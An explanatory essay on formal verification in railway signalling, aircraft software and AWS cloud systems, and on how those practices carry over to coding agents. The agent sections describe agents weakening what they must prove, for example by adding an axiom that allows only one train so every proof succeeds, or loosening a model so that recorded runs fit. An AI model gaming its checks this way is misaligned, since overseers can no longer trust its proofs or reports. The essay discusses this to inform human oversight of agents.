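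### What the proofs did not cover

Proofs in B can't reveal a mistake in the specification, just as the bank's proof couldn't reveal the missing daily limit. Lecomte describes a metro pilot whose software passed every proof but couldn't stop a train precisely at a platform. The specification, which the engineers had reconstructed from an older system of wired logic, was wrong.

Requirements for these systems began as prose, and experts had to decide whether the formal version meant the same thing. Lecomte says that a sentence of two or three lines can become a full page of mathematics once someone spells out the technical terms, and that comparing the two is highly prone to human error. Spotting a mistake requires understanding both the mathematics and the railway, and an engineer or signalling expert may understand only one of them.

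Abrial and others developed Event-B partly to deal with errors of this kind. It describes a whole system, including equipment and procedures, before anyone specifies the software. Abrial (2010), in the lecture *Cars on a Bridge*, compares refinement to an observer zooming in to see more details. Event-B has events instead of operations. An event can happen when its guard, a condition on the state, is true. One of the refinement obligations concerns guards:

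```
I and J and H  ⇒  G
```

*H* is the guard of the concrete event and *G* is the guard of the abstract one. This obligation means that the concrete event may happen only when the abstract event could have. Another obligation requires the concrete event's effect to match one that the abstract event allows. Guards can therefore become stricter at each step, and a system in which no event can happen satisfies both obligations, so engineers have to prove separately that the system can keep running.

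Lecomte gives an example from outside the railways. A team modelled a USB device and proved the model correct, but one guard was too strict, so the device didn't follow the USB protocol. The team noticed only when they animated the model, which means running it step by step and watching what it does. Leuschel, who develops an animation tool called ProB, describes a proved model of a parsing algorithm whose axioms turned out to contradict each other, which made the proofs meaningless, just as contradictory preconditions do.

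Formal models can also expose mistakes in the requirements themselves. Engineers from Thales and the University of Düsseldorf modelled a new European scheme to let trains follow each other more closely, and Leuschel reports that they found over 50 issues in various versions of its specification.

For the signalling on New York's subway Line 7, ClearSy tried to make the argument easier for people to check by writing separate Event-B models instead of one huge one. Lecomte and colleagues say that each model was one or two pages long and understandable to a non-expert. An earlier chip project had taken tens of refinements and needed ClearSy's best practitioners.

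The proofs also assumed that the computer would execute the program correctly. A memory fault could change slot(s) from 7 to 0, and the software would then treat an occupied section as free. *Météor* (Behm, Benoit and colleagues, 1999) explains that Line 14 combined B with a "Vital Coded Processor", which stores each value with a check code and carries the code through every calculation, so that a hardware fault shows up as a mismatch.

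ClearSy later built a cheaper platform with the same purpose. It uses two different translators to turn one B program into machine code and runs both versions on each of two processors. If any of the four results differs, the faulty processor restarts. The comparison can also catch a mistake in one of the translators, which the proofs of the B program don't cover.

Even correct software needs correct data. The array in the track example works for any number of sections, but someone has to enter how many there are, how long each is and which signals protect it. In the early 2000s, engineers checked such data by hand. Lecomte and colleagues describe about 100,000 items, which had to satisfy 1,000 rules and kept changing as the line was built. Each check usually took more than six months.

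From 2003 ClearSy wrote the rules in the mathematical language of B and had a program evaluate them. One rule requires every signal inside the territory controlled by a given computer to be on that computer's list. If one is missing, the program reports which one. The check then took minutes, although people still had to write the rules, some of which ran to ten pages. Independent engineers read each rule and tested whether it caught the errors it was meant to catch. RATP built a similar tool, OVADO, and has used it on Lines 1, 3, 5 and 9.

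### What carries over to coding agents

Refinement suits an unreliable author because people can accept a step without trusting whoever wrote it. *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (2026) applies the idea to hardware design. A language model answers design questions that the specification leaves open, and a separate engine turns each answer into a refinement step. The engine accepts only steps whose obligations it can prove, so a bad answer wastes time but can't produce a design that violates the specification, provided that the refinement rules are sound.

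Small steps also seem to help agents succeed. In *Event-B Agent*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, a 2025 model, build Event-B models of 27 systems from prose requirements. For the nine most complex systems, the agent covered and proved 94% of the requirements when it planned a series of refinements, and 75% when it built each model in a single step. For the nine simplest, refinement made little difference.

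The agent proved 97.9% of all obligations, but only 92.6% of those that connect one refinement to the next, and 82% for the most complex systems. The railway projects proved every obligation. This matters because if even one refinement step is unproved, a property proved for the most abstract model may not hold for the most detailed one.

When a proof failed, the agent could repair either the proof or the model, so it could also change what it was trying to prove. About 38% of the repair actions that helped to complete a proof changed the model, and another 19% changed both model and proof, for instance by adding an axiom. Many such repairs are legitimate, since the first draft of a model often contains mistakes. But in the track example, an agent that had forgotten to require an empty section could add the axiom *T* = 1, which allows only one train on the line. Every proof would then succeed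 because there would be no second train to meet.

The lock on an approved specification must therefore also cover its axioms. Agents could still be allowed to write code, intermediate models and gluing invariants, all of which the prover checks. Lecomte and colleagues note that a specification should be abstract enough to differ from the implementation, since otherwise engineers only prove that a copy matches the original. An agent that writes its specification after its code could easily make that mistake.

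RATP's checks on finished software may be an even closer model for overseeing agents. RATP wrote the safety requirements itself and tested the delivered code against them. It didn't choose how its suppliers worked or rely on their account of what they had proved.

Other conditions behind the railway record will be harder to reproduce. Line 14's safety software did the same job for years without a new version, and manufacturers reuse their B models from one metro to the next, so the work of specifying a train pilot benefits many projects. The requirements for most software change every few weeks, and people have to decide on each change.

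The railways also had people who could make those decisions. Lecomte and colleagues describe a usual team as software engineers who can handle abstraction and a resident expert, often with a PhD, who settles technical questions. A company that adopts agents to employ fewer specialists may have nobody who can tell whether a mathematical specification matches what the business intended.

The use of B for software has also remained largely confined to certain railway applications since 1994, as Lecomte and colleagues acknowledge. These applications are unusually easy to reason about. A train pilot runs one main function over and over, and ClearSy's newer platform allows no operating system, no parallel tasks and no interruptions that change the program's variables. Such software mostly has to prevent a few clearly defined disasters, and stopping the train is usually a safe response when something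 goes wrong. The bank's withdrawal function, by contrast, shares its accounts with many other programs running at the same time, and refusing every withdrawal would not be a safe response to a fault.

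## Requirements and independent checking in aircraft software

Companies that write airliner software also have to show regulators that their code meets its specification, but they usually write much of the specification in prose. They follow a standard called DO-178, whose current version, DO-178C, dates from 2011. Developers must link each piece of code to a requirement, test the code against that requirement and have other people check much of the work. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that no deaths had been attributed to software that implemented its requirements wrongly since the previous version, DO-178B, came out in 1992. It also reports that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development.

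### From system requirements to tested code

Developers use the requirements for a whole aircraft system to write high-level requirements for its software, and then low-level requirements detailed enough to code from. One such system is the ground spoilers, panels on the wing that rise after landing to press the wheels onto the runway. If they rose in flight, the aircraft could crash. The table uses a simplified version of the rule for raising them on the Airbus A320 in the early 1990s.

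| Level | Ground spoiler example |
|---|---|
| System requirement | The ground spoilers deploy after landing and never in flight. |
| High-level requirement | The aircraft counts as landed if both main landing-gear legs carry weight or the wheels turn faster than 72 knots. |
| Low-level requirement | The function `on_ground` returns true exactly when (`left` and `right`) or `speed > 72`. |
| Source code | A few lines of C that calculate this condition |

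Engineers record the links between levels and follow them down to check that code implements each requirement, and up to check that each piece of code has a reason to exist. If a programmer had added a maintenance command that raises the spoilers at any time, the command wouldn't link to any requirement. DO-178C calls this extraneous code and doesn't allow it. Designers sometimes need requirements that don't follow from any higher-level one, such as how often to read a sensor. These are called derived requirements, and the people responsible for the safety of the whole system have to assess them.

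Engineers write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests exercised. For Level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own. The spoiler rule has three conditions and eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough:

| Left leg carries weight | Right leg carries weight | Wheels above 72 knots | Expected result |
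|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Landed |
| No | Yes | No | Not landed |
| Yes | No | No | Not landed |
| Yes | No | Yes | Landed |

Any code that these tests never reach points to a missing test, a missing requirement or extraneous code.

Under DO-178C, a check is independent if someone other than the item's developer carries it out. A tool can take that person's place. The number of objectives that require independence depends on how dangerous a failure would be. It is 30 of 71 at Level A and 2 of 26 at Level D, where a failure would have only minor effects.

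### What a proof can replace

A supplement called DO-333 lets developers replace some tests with proofs. A proof doesn't run the code, so there is no test coverage to measure, and DO-333 requires other evidence instead. Developers must prove every requirement and justify every assumption behind the proof, such as the range of values a sensor can send. They must also show that the requirements specify an output for every possible input, and that each output depends only on the inputs the design connects to it.

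They also have to look for extraneous code without relying on formal analysis. Moy and Ledinot explain that any formal tool precise enough to be practical would miss some extraneous code, and DO-178C doesn't allow tools that miss what they are supposed to find.

The spoiler rule passes the completeness test because it gives an answer for all eight combinations. The answers could still be wrong, or the engineers could have missed a requirement. Moy and Ledinot say that formal methods can't solve the general problem of finding missing requirements.

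Developers must also provide evidence about the proof tool. In *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, Souyris, Wiels and colleagues describe how Airbus did this under DO-178B. Engineers ran the tool on representative cases and checked that it gave the expected results. This is much weaker evidence than RATP demanded for its railway prover, whose mathematical rules were proved. NASA has since funded research on the problem, including a study by Bush, Oglesby and Bhatt of the ways such tools can be unsound, and a simulated qualification of the Kind 2 model checker by Rockwell Collins.

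A proof about source code also does not show that the compiler translated the code correctly, so developers need separate evidence for that, and they still have to run the software on the real hardware. Souyris and colleagues add that Airbus often develops the hardware and software for a new aircraft almost from scratch, so software tests also help it find hardware faults.

### Unit proofs at Airbus

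Since 2002, Airbus has used proofs in place of some unit tests, which check one function at a time. During detailed design, an engineer writes the low-level requirements for each function as preconditions and postconditions. A tool called Caveat then tries to prove that the function's C code meets them. Moy and Ledinot report that Airbus used these unit proofs for parts of the critical software on the A380, A350 and A400M, and that the proofs took less effort overall than unit tests, mainly because engineers could rerun them after each change.

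Airbus later built a larger system around the same idea. Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, in *Formalise to automate*, give the example of a function that reports whether a data transfer has finished. It reads two bits from a hardware register, one for "busy" and one for "error". The contract has three cases:

```
busy                    ->  return BUSY
not busy and error      ->  return ERROR
not busy and no error   ->  return OK
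```

A proof tool checks that the cases cover every possible input. The contract also requires the function to read the register exactly once, which a test of the returned value alone might not check. The proof of this function was fully automatic.

About 90% of the code was suitable for unit proof, and about 90% of the proofs were automatic once engineers had supplied the loop invariants. Airbus missed its target of cutting the cost of design and unit verification by 75%. Brahmi and colleagues were confident of a 50% gain in productivity on the first two projects, but they had no definite measurements yet.

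Unit proofs are also narrow, because each one covers a single function and replaces the functions it calls with descriptions of them. Souyris and colleagues point out that this misses mistakes in which one function is written with a wrong assumption about what another does. Airbus kept its high-level requirements in prose and tested the combined software against them. The low-level contracts are so close to the code that reading the data-transfer contract takes almost as much effort as reading the function. The proofs cover every input, but people still have to judge whether thousands of small contracts together meet the aircraft's needs.

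### Proving that flight-control code cannot crash

Some properties are required of almost every program, so nobody has to write a new specification for them. A program should never divide by zero, read past the end of an array or produce a number too large to store. Astrée, an analyser developed at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, is designed to prove that a C program has no such run-time errors.

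Astrée uses abstract interpretation, calculating with ranges of values instead of individual values. If it finds that a divisor always lies between 3 and 10, the division is safe. The calculated range includes every value that can occur, but it may be too wide. If Astrée calculates 0 to 10 when the true range is 3 to 10, it gives a false alarm. According to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, the tool proved in November 2003 that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 had no run-time errors. The program had 132,000 lines, and the analysis took 80 minutes.

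Delmas and Souyris, in *Astrée*, describe how Airbus engineers got a similar result on another control program, with about 200,000 lines and over 10,000 global variables. Each run took about six hours, and the first produced 467 alarms. Many came from one frequently used operation whose ranges grew far too wide. The engineers couldn't fix this themselves, so the tool's developers added a setting that cut the number to 327. The engineers then told Astrée to analyse an interpolation function separately for each position in its table, which left 11 alarms.

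At least one of the 11 alarms was a real error. The program checked that two hardware inputs were large enough and then divided by their sum, but it read the inputs again for the division. If both had dropped to zero in the meantime, it would have divided by zero. A test would reveal this only if it changed the inputs between the two reads. The engineers eventually reduced the alarms to zero. They had to investigate every one, because Astrée assumes that the program stops at an error, so one real error can hide others further on.

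Dassault Aviation used similar tools to check that abnormal inputs can't break the assumptions inside the flight-control software of its business jets. Moy and Ledinot report that an expert needed about a month to set up the analysis, which then saved about a month of manual work on each release. A group independent of the developers could then rerun the analysis without the expert until the algorithms changed substantially.

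### Model checking compared with testing

Rockwell Collins, an American avionics company, applied model checking to diagrams from which engineers generate code. *Software Model Checking Takes Off* (Miller, Whalen and Cofer, 2010) introduces the method with a microwave oven that must never cook with its door open. The model checker found a sequence in which the oven kept cooking after somebody opened the door. Two rules applied at that moment, one to count down the remaining time and one to suspend cooking, and the designers had given the countdown priority.

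In one of the largest applications of its tools, the company checked the software that decides which information appears on which cockpit screen, including after a screen or data source has failed. The design had 16,117 basic blocks in five components, and the largest component could reach about 1.5 × 10<sup>37</sup> states. Engineers checked 563 properties and found 98 errors in early versions. By the end of the project, the developers were rerunning the checks after every design change.

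A second project compared model checking with testing. Two independent teams worked from the same requirements for the flight-control software of a Lockheed Martin unmanned aircraft. They examined the part that manages redundant components. The model-checking team wrote 62 properties and found 12 errors, while the testing team found none.

Those numbers make the comparison look more one-sided than it was. The testing team spent only about half as much time and, according to Miller and colleagues, did not run a comprehensive test programme. None of the 12 errors was serious enough to affect flight safety. Three concerned requirements the developers hadn't implemented yet, and one was redundant. Still, many of the errors appeared only when several failures happened in a particular order or almost at once, and tests rarely cover such combinations. Two of the errors led to changes in the requirements.

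Model checking was harder for software that relied on floating-point arithmetic. In a third project, the team had to replace floating-point numbers with less precise ones that the tool could handle. The team found five errors, but because of the lost precision, a successful check no longer proved the original design correct.

Miller and colleagues also had no way to tell when they had written enough properties. Testers can measure how much of the code their tests cover, but nobody had an equivalent measure for a set of properties. Each additional property tended to reveal more errors, so the 563 properties for the cockpit screens may still have missed some.

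### When the requirement is wrong

The spoiler rule was part of the software on a Lufthansa A320 that landed in Warsaw on 14 September 1993. The runway was wet, and there was a tailwind. The crew had been warned of wind shear, so they flew faster than usual and landed with the aircraft banked to the right. The right landing gear touched down about nine seconds before the left.

During those nine seconds, only one leg carried weight, and the wheels were sliding on the water instead of spinning up to 72 knots. This matches the second row of the test table, where the expected result is "not landed". The software kept the spoilers down. It also blocked reverse thrust, which required weight on both legs, and the pilots couldn't override it. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died.

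Polish investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions but also cited design features that limited the use of the brakes. The software had met its requirements. A tester working from those requirements would have marked the second row as a pass, and so would a second, independent tester using the same table. A proof would have confirmed the same result for every wheel speed up to 72 knots. The accident also doesn't count against the safety record that Moy and Ledinot report, because that record covers only software that implemented its requirements wrongly.

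Finding the mistake required knowing how an aircraft behaves when it lands on one wheel on a wet runway. Someone with that knowledge could have asked what the software would do in that case and seen that it would be dangerous.

Wrong or missing requirements also caused many of the problems on two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, studied errors that engineers found during integration and system testing, of which 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo could have had serious or catastrophic effects. For each one, Lutz looked for the fault in the program, the human mistake that led to it and the weakness in the development process that made the mistake more likely.

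About half of the safety-related faults (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo) were functions that behaved incorrectly. Others were wrong values in a condition or missing operations, such as a check that an input was reasonable. The main human cause of all these faults was that somebody failed to recognise or understand a requirement. In nearly half of the safety-related errors of this kind, the requirement was missing. Errors without safety consequences more often came from the design phase.

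Faults in the connections between components, by contrast, came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between programmers and the engineers responsible for the whole system. Programmers didn't know how the hardware behaved or hadn't been told about a change. Lutz recommended formal specifications alongside the prose, more informal conversation between teams, and requirements for how the software should respond to unexpected conditions.

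These are old projects, and engineers caught the errors before anyone relied on the software, so the percentages may not apply to failures in service. Later findings are similar, though. NASA (2013) describes a review of spacecraft software that traced most of 130 root causes to a poor understanding of a function or interface rather than to coding errors. Moy and Ledinot likewise say that errors in systems already in use tend to be in the requirements.

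### Tracing and independence with agents

Tracing would help reviewers catch agents that do more than anyone asked. If the bank's agent had put its withdrawal fee in a function without a contract, no proof would have failed, but a reviewer tracing the code back to the requirements would have found none for a fee.

An agent that writes its own links could attach the fee to a requirement about "account maintenance", so someone has to check whether the requirement calls for the code. One partial check is to remove the code and rerun the tests and proofs for that requirement. If they all still pass, either the code is unnecessary or the tests and proofs are too weak.

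Agents also make many small decisions that the specification leaves open, such as whether a daily limit resets at midnight. In aviation, each of these would count as a derived requirement. If agents had to list these decisions separately, people could review them without searching the code.

Independence is harder to reproduce. If one model writes the specification, the code and the tests, all three can contain the same misreading of the request. A fresh copy of the model that hasn't seen the code does better, as Sion and April found with planted faults, but it may still misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. Similarly, when separate teams of people wrote programs from one specification, the programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would explain.

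Lutz's findings also suggest a limit to how far teams should separate the agents. A checking agent needs information about what people want, how the hardware behaves and what has changed. If it receives only the specification, it can't detect what the specification leaves out. A checker with information about wet runways might have questioned the 72-knot rule.

Moy and Ledinot note that aircraft developers rarely qualify a compiler, because this takes too much work, and instead check the machine code it produces. This lets them use the compiler without trusting it fully. They could check a coding agent's output in the same way, but an agent often starts from prose, which is less precise than the source code a compiler starts from. To make the check as strict, somebody would first have to write and approve requirements as detailed as the ones Airbus engineers write for each function.

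## Models, proofs and tests in cloud systems

Line 14's safety software stayed at version 1.0 for years, but cloud companies change their software constantly, often while customers are using it. Their engineers therefore can't settle a specification once and build to it for a decade. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage, has published detailed accounts of how its engineers use specifications. Some teams check a model of the design before they write the code. Others test the code against a much simpler version of itself. AWS engineers also prove the code correct for a few critical programs.

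### Checking a design before writing the code

Suppose the bank keeps a record of each withdrawal on three servers, so that the record survives if one of them fails. A server first holds the record in memory and later copies it to disk. Waiting for disks is slow, so the designers decide that only two servers need to have the record in memory before the system tells the customer that the withdrawal is saved.

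Engineers can describe this design in TLA+, a modelling language developed by Leslie Lamport. A TLA+ model has variables, which together make up the state, and actions, which change the state. In simplified notation:

```
STATE      memory, disk     the sets of servers holding the record
           acked            whether the customer has a confirmation

INITIALLY  memory = {}   and  disk = {}   and  acked = FALSE

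Receive(s)     memory' = memory ∪ {s}
Flush(s)       s ∈ memory         and  disk' = disk ∪ {s}
Acknowledge    card(memory) ≥ 2   and  acked' = TRUE
Crash(s)       memory' = memory − {s}

INVARIANT  acked  ⇒  memory ∪ disk ≠ {}
```

A prime marks a variable's value after the step, and variables that an action doesn't mention stay the same. A server that crashes loses its memory but keeps its disk. The invariant means that once the customer has a confirmation, at least one copy of the record exists.

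The model checker TLC would find a failure in this design after five steps: server A receives the record, server B receives it, the bank confirms the withdrawal, A crashes and B crashes. The customer now has a confirmation for a withdrawal that no server has a record of. If the designers change `Acknowledge` to require two copies on disk, the model has 96 reachable states, and none breaks the invariant.

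With ten servers instead of three, the same model would have about 2.1 million states and would still describe only one withdrawal. Engineers therefore check small versions of a system and leave out most of the detail. A design that never confirms a withdrawal also satisfies the invariant, so the bank would add a liveness property, which states what must eventually happen, such as a confirmation for every withdrawal.

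By 2015, seven teams at Amazon had used TLA+ on ten large systems, according to the company's report *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*. One was DynamoDB, a database that copies customers' data across several data centres. Its designer had already written informal proofs, simulated lost and reordered messages, and run long stress tests. TLC, the TLA+ model checker, then found a bug that could lose data after a particular combination of failures and recovery steps. The bug had gone unnoticed in design reviews, code reviews and testing, and the shortest sequence that triggered it had 35 steps.

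Another team had a bug that surfaced only after months of testing. An engineer spent two weeks learning TLA+ and modelling the algorithm, and TLC found the bug in seconds. It also showed that the fix the team had designed and reviewed didn't work, because the same problem could still occur in a different way.

Engineers who hear about TLA+ usually ask how they can tell that the running program follows the checked design, and the report's answer is "we do not know". At the bank, a programmer might write code that asks the operating system to save the record, then confirms the withdrawal as soon as the request returns. Operating systems often return before the data reach the disk, so the program could lose the withdrawal even though the corrected model is right.

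The earlier report had said that engineers got useful results from TLA+ within two or three weeks. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, a 2025 update by Brooker and Desai, reports that as more teams tried TLA+ over the next decade, many struggled with its mathematical style. Amazon therefore turned to P, an existing language that describes a system as separate machines sending each other messages, which is closer to how most of Amazon's programmers already think. The company has been developing P further since 2019. The team behind S3, Amazon's file storage service, used P when it changed the service so that a customer who reads a file immediately after saving it always gets the new version. By checking the P model, the team removed several design bugs early.

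In 2023 Amazon also built a tool called PObserve, which takes logs from a running system and checks whether the P model allows what happened. This helps find places where the code departs from the model. If the bank's program confirmed a withdrawal with only one copy on disk, PObserve could detect it, provided the program logged both events. But it can detect an error only after it has happened, in a test or in production.

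### Testing code against a simpler version of itself

Engineers can also write a model as an ordinary program and run it next to the real one. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes how engineers did this for ShardStore, the software that stores customers' data on S3's disks. ShardStore had 44,048 lines of code and changed often. The engineers wrote a simple version of each component, called a reference model, and the models totaled 450 lines. For example, ShardStore finds data through an index with a complicated layout on disk, while the reference model of that index is a plain table of keys and values in memory.

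A test program generates a random sequence of operations, such as saving a value, reading it back, cleaning up the disk and restarting. It performs each operation on both versions and compares the results. The engineers run tens of millions of these sequences before each release.

Crashes are harder to test because ShardStore is allowed to lose data it hasn't yet reported as safely stored. The two versions can therefore differ without either being wrong, so after each simulated crash the test checks only that everything ShardStore had reported as safely stored is still there. This is close to the invariant in the bank's TLA+ model, but the engineers are testing it on the real code.

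To check operations that run at the same time, the engineers used tools that try different orderings of the steps. They could try every ordering for small pieces of code, but the largest tests had over a million steps, so they sampled orderings at random for those. They didn't check crashes during simultaneous operations because they had found no effective way to automate those checks.

These methods stopped 16 problems from reaching customers. Five involved ordinary operation, five involved crashes and six involved simultaneous operations. One bug could lose data only if three things happened together: a block of data was just long enough to spill onto a second page of the disk, a crash destroyed only that page, and part of a random identifier matched a two-byte marker. The tests found this bug before the developer had submitted the change for review.

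Two of the 16 problems were mistakes in the reference models. For one of them, the first failing test had 61 operations, and the testing tool automatically cut it to six. The shorter test helps because a failed comparison shows only that the model and the implementation disagree, and a person then has to work out which is wrong.

The tests also missed a bug that a person found by reading the code. A developer had added a cache, which keeps recently used data in memory. The tests gave the cache so much space that they rarely ran the code that handles data missing from it. Once the engineers made the cache smaller, the tests found the bug. The engineers now measure which parts of the code their tests reach.

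Two specialists in formal methods spent nine months on the first version, and a third joined them for three months. They started in specialist modelling languages but switched to Rust, the language ShardStore is written in, so that its developers could maintain the models. Developers also use the models as stand-ins for real components in their everyday tests, which gives them a reason to keep the models current.

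### Adding proofs about the model

A reference model can itself be wrong, and ShardStore's engineers had only begun to experiment with proofs about theirs. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that went further. Companies use the Cedar language to write rules about who may do what, such as one that bars interns from creating new task lists. Cedar allows a request if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it.

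The engineers wrote a model of Cedar in Lean and a separate production version in Rust. They proved properties of the model, including that a rule forbidding a request always overrides one permitting it. They then compared the two versions on millions of random inputs, running each kind of test for six hours a day. They didn't prove properties of the Rust code because the available tools couldn't handle enough of the language.

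Building the model and proving it correct exposed four bugs, all in the validator, which checks customers' rules for mistakes before use. One bug made the validator run forever on certain inputs. Lean requires a proof that every function finishes, and the engineers found the bug when they tried to write that proof. Random testing had missed the bug because it was extremely unlikely to generate an input that triggered it.

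Random testing found 21 other bugs, ten by comparing the Rust code with the Lean model and 11 by testing properties of the Rust code directly. Eight of those 11 were in the parser, which reads the text of rules, and the formatter, which lays it out. Neither had a Lean model.

Some disagreements revealed design questions that nobody had settled. An early version of Cedar let rules refer to the length of a text string, but the Lean and Rust versions counted length differently. An accented letter, for example, can count as one character or as several bytes. The engineers removed the feature because they decided it would confuse users more than it helped them. If one agent had written both the Lean and Rust versions with the same idea of length, their results would have matched and nobody would have considered the question.

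Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that random testing missed. Three needed inputs that the tests were unlikely to generate, three needed malformed inputs that the tests didn't try, and three were in functions that the tests never called. Even tests that ran every line could be weak. In a typical run of one test, 35.5% of the conditions in the generated rules were just "true" or "false", so they exercised almost none of the logic for evaluating conditions. The engineers added a second generator that reduced the share to 9.7%.

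### Replacing a running system with proved code

AWS uses its own program to decide whether to allow a request. More than 200 services together call it over a billion times a second. A mistake could lock out customers or give strangers access to their data. In 2019 the engineers decided that reviews and tests no longer gave them enough confidence to change the program, and they spent four years building a formally verified replacement. Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues describe the project in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*.

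The central rule is short:

```
decide(policies, request) =
  if any policy denies the request        then  DENY
  else if any policy allows the request   then  ALLOW
  else                                          DENY (by default)
```

Most of the difficulty was in defining when a policy matches a request. Customers relied on the old program's exact behaviour, so the engineers worked out the specification from its code and documentation. They then compared an early version of the specification with the old program on generated inputs and found 13 differences. They also proved 52 properties they expected the specification to have, such as that a denial always overrides a permission.

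They wrote the new program in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Each part of the program has a postcondition requiring it to return the same result as the matching part of the specification. The specification could therefore be simple and slow while the program was fast. For example, a policy can cover every file whose name matches `photo-*.jpg`. The specification of this matching rule is a few lines long but can take exponential time on long names. The production version is longer but much faster, and the proof shows that both always return the same result. A person can learn what the program does by reading the specification.

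The full proof assumed that 1,557 lines describing how Java's standard libraries behave were correct, and people still read the code. The engineers had to translate the program from Dafny into Java to run it, and they wrote their own compiler because the standard one produced slow, unreadable code. They wanted readable Java so that the people who ran the old program, most of whom didn't know Dafny, could review the new one.

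During 2023 the engineers ran the new program alongside the old one on real requests, without letting it decide anything. They started with 0.1% of requests and gradually increased the share to 100%. The comparison exposed seven mismatches, all caused by mistakes or omissions in the specification. The engineers found no errors in the proofs or the tools. After eight versions, the new program agreed with the old one on 10<sup>15</sup> requests, about as many as AWS handles in 12 days. It went into service in 2024 without incident and made decisions three times as fast as the old one.

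| System | Specification | Production code | How engineers compared them | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShardStore | 450 lines of Rust | 44,048 lines of Rust | Random tests and searches through orderings | 16 problems, two of them in the reference models |
| Cedar | 1,673 lines of Lean | 15,693 lines of Rust | Random tests, with proofs about the specification | 21 bugs by testing, four by modelling and proof |
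| AWS authorization | 11,570 lines of Dafny, including proofs | 3,303 lines of Java | Proof, then comparison with the old program | 13 early differences and seven on live requests |

The engineers could find the seven late mismatches only because an older program already gave the answers customers expected. An agent building something new has no such program to compare with. No earlier version of the bank's software has the daily limit, so only a person's judgement can show that the limit should apply to customers rather than accounts.

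Frequent changes also disrupted the proofs, which could fail after an unrelated edit or a new tool version even though the code was still correct. These failures delayed releases by up to 14 days. The engineers rewrote the most fragile proofs in more explicit steps, which cut the number of fragile proof obligations from 41 to four. In one part of the program, the proofs grew from 300 lines to 1,100. Agents might take over this kind of repair, but people would then have to know what an agent's proof assumes.

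The specification remains useful to study. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal model of how AWS's different types of policy interact and a tool for analysing them.

### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, customers in Amazon's Northern Virginia region could no longer connect to the DynamoDB database. Engineers had checked DynamoDB's design with TLA+ more than a decade earlier. DynamoDB recovered in about three hours, but problems in other services lasted until the following afternoon. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to the system that manages DynamoDB's network addresses.

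In that system, a program called the Planner regularly produces new plans for where to send customers' traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the one in use. On 19 October, one Enactor passed this check and was then unusually delayed. Meanwhile, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow Enactor then overwrote the new plan with its old one, and the second Enactor deleted that old plan while it was in use. This removed every address for DynamoDB in the region and left the system unable to recover without human help.

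The outage shows that a company with long experience of model checking can still have a serious ordering bug in a system that customers depend on. It isn't evidence that model checking failed, because AWS doesn't mention formal methods in its account or say whether anyone had modelled this system. AWS also doesn't attribute the outage to the replication design that engineers had checked.

A small model could have exposed this kind of bug. Suppose plan 0 is in use, and clean-up deletes every plan older than the one just applied. The invariant is that the plan in use still exists. Five steps are enough to break it:

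1. Enactor A checks that plan 1 is newer than plan 0.
2. Enactor B checks that plan 2 is newer than plan 0.
3. Enactor B applies plan 2.
4. Enactor A applies plan 1.
5. Enactor B deletes plan 1.

TLC would find this only if the model treated checking a plan and applying it as separate steps. If the model combined them, Enactor A could never apply plan 1 after plan 2, and TLC would report no problem. The same applies to the example of two cash machines that both read a balance of 100. The modeller has to decide which steps other programs can interrupt, which depends on details of the code.

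Overload caused part of the later disruption. Once DynamoDB was back, a system that manages Amazon's servers had so much work waiting that tasks expired before it could finish them. The 2015 report had already stated that its authors had no feasible way to predict such slowdowns with a formal model.

### Agents that write the model

Writing a faithful model of a system used to take experts months, which is one reason so many systems don't have one. *Specula* (Cheng, Pial and colleagues, 2026) gives the whole job to coding agents. They write a TLA+ model of an existing program, search the model for bugs and then try to reproduce each bug in the real program. People don't take part until the results are ready.

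The agents first write invariants and must cite evidence for each one from the code, its comments, bug reports, past changes or documentation. They then model only what could affect those invariants. For example, when modelling a table that many programs use at once, the agents included how it stores entries, because one invariant required that no entry is ever lost. They left out the formula that decides where an entry goes. They also make smaller models for particular situations, such as a server losing its vote, so that TLC can search them in a reasonable time.

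To test whether a model matches the code, the agents add code to the program that records what it does, then run it. TLC checks whether the model allows each recorded run. If it doesn't, the model is wrong and an agent has to repair it.

An agent could pass this test by making the model allow almost anything. For example, if the model lets servers vote for any candidate at any time, it can follow every recorded election. Specula therefore also uses TLC to check the repaired model against the invariants, since a model that allows too much will usually break one of them. In the model of Kudu, a database, an agent let a server overwrite the end of its log whenever a message arrived, to make a recorded run fit. TLC then found that a delayed message could erase an entry the servers had already agreed on. The correct rule was to overwrite entries only when they conflict.

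When a model breaks an invariant, an agent writes a test that makes the real program go wrong in the same way. The test may add delays to force a particular order of events, but it may not put the program into an illegal state or change its logic.

Specula found 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems, including MongoDB, of which 207 were new. Cheng and colleagues had reported 89 of them to developers, who had confirmed 68 and fixed 24. Model checking revealed 200 of the 249, and the agents noticed the others while reading and modelling the code. On five of the systems, Specula found 62 bugs, while the same agent found two on its own and three with only the standard TLA+ tools. Knowing TLA+ made little difference without a process for testing the model against the code.

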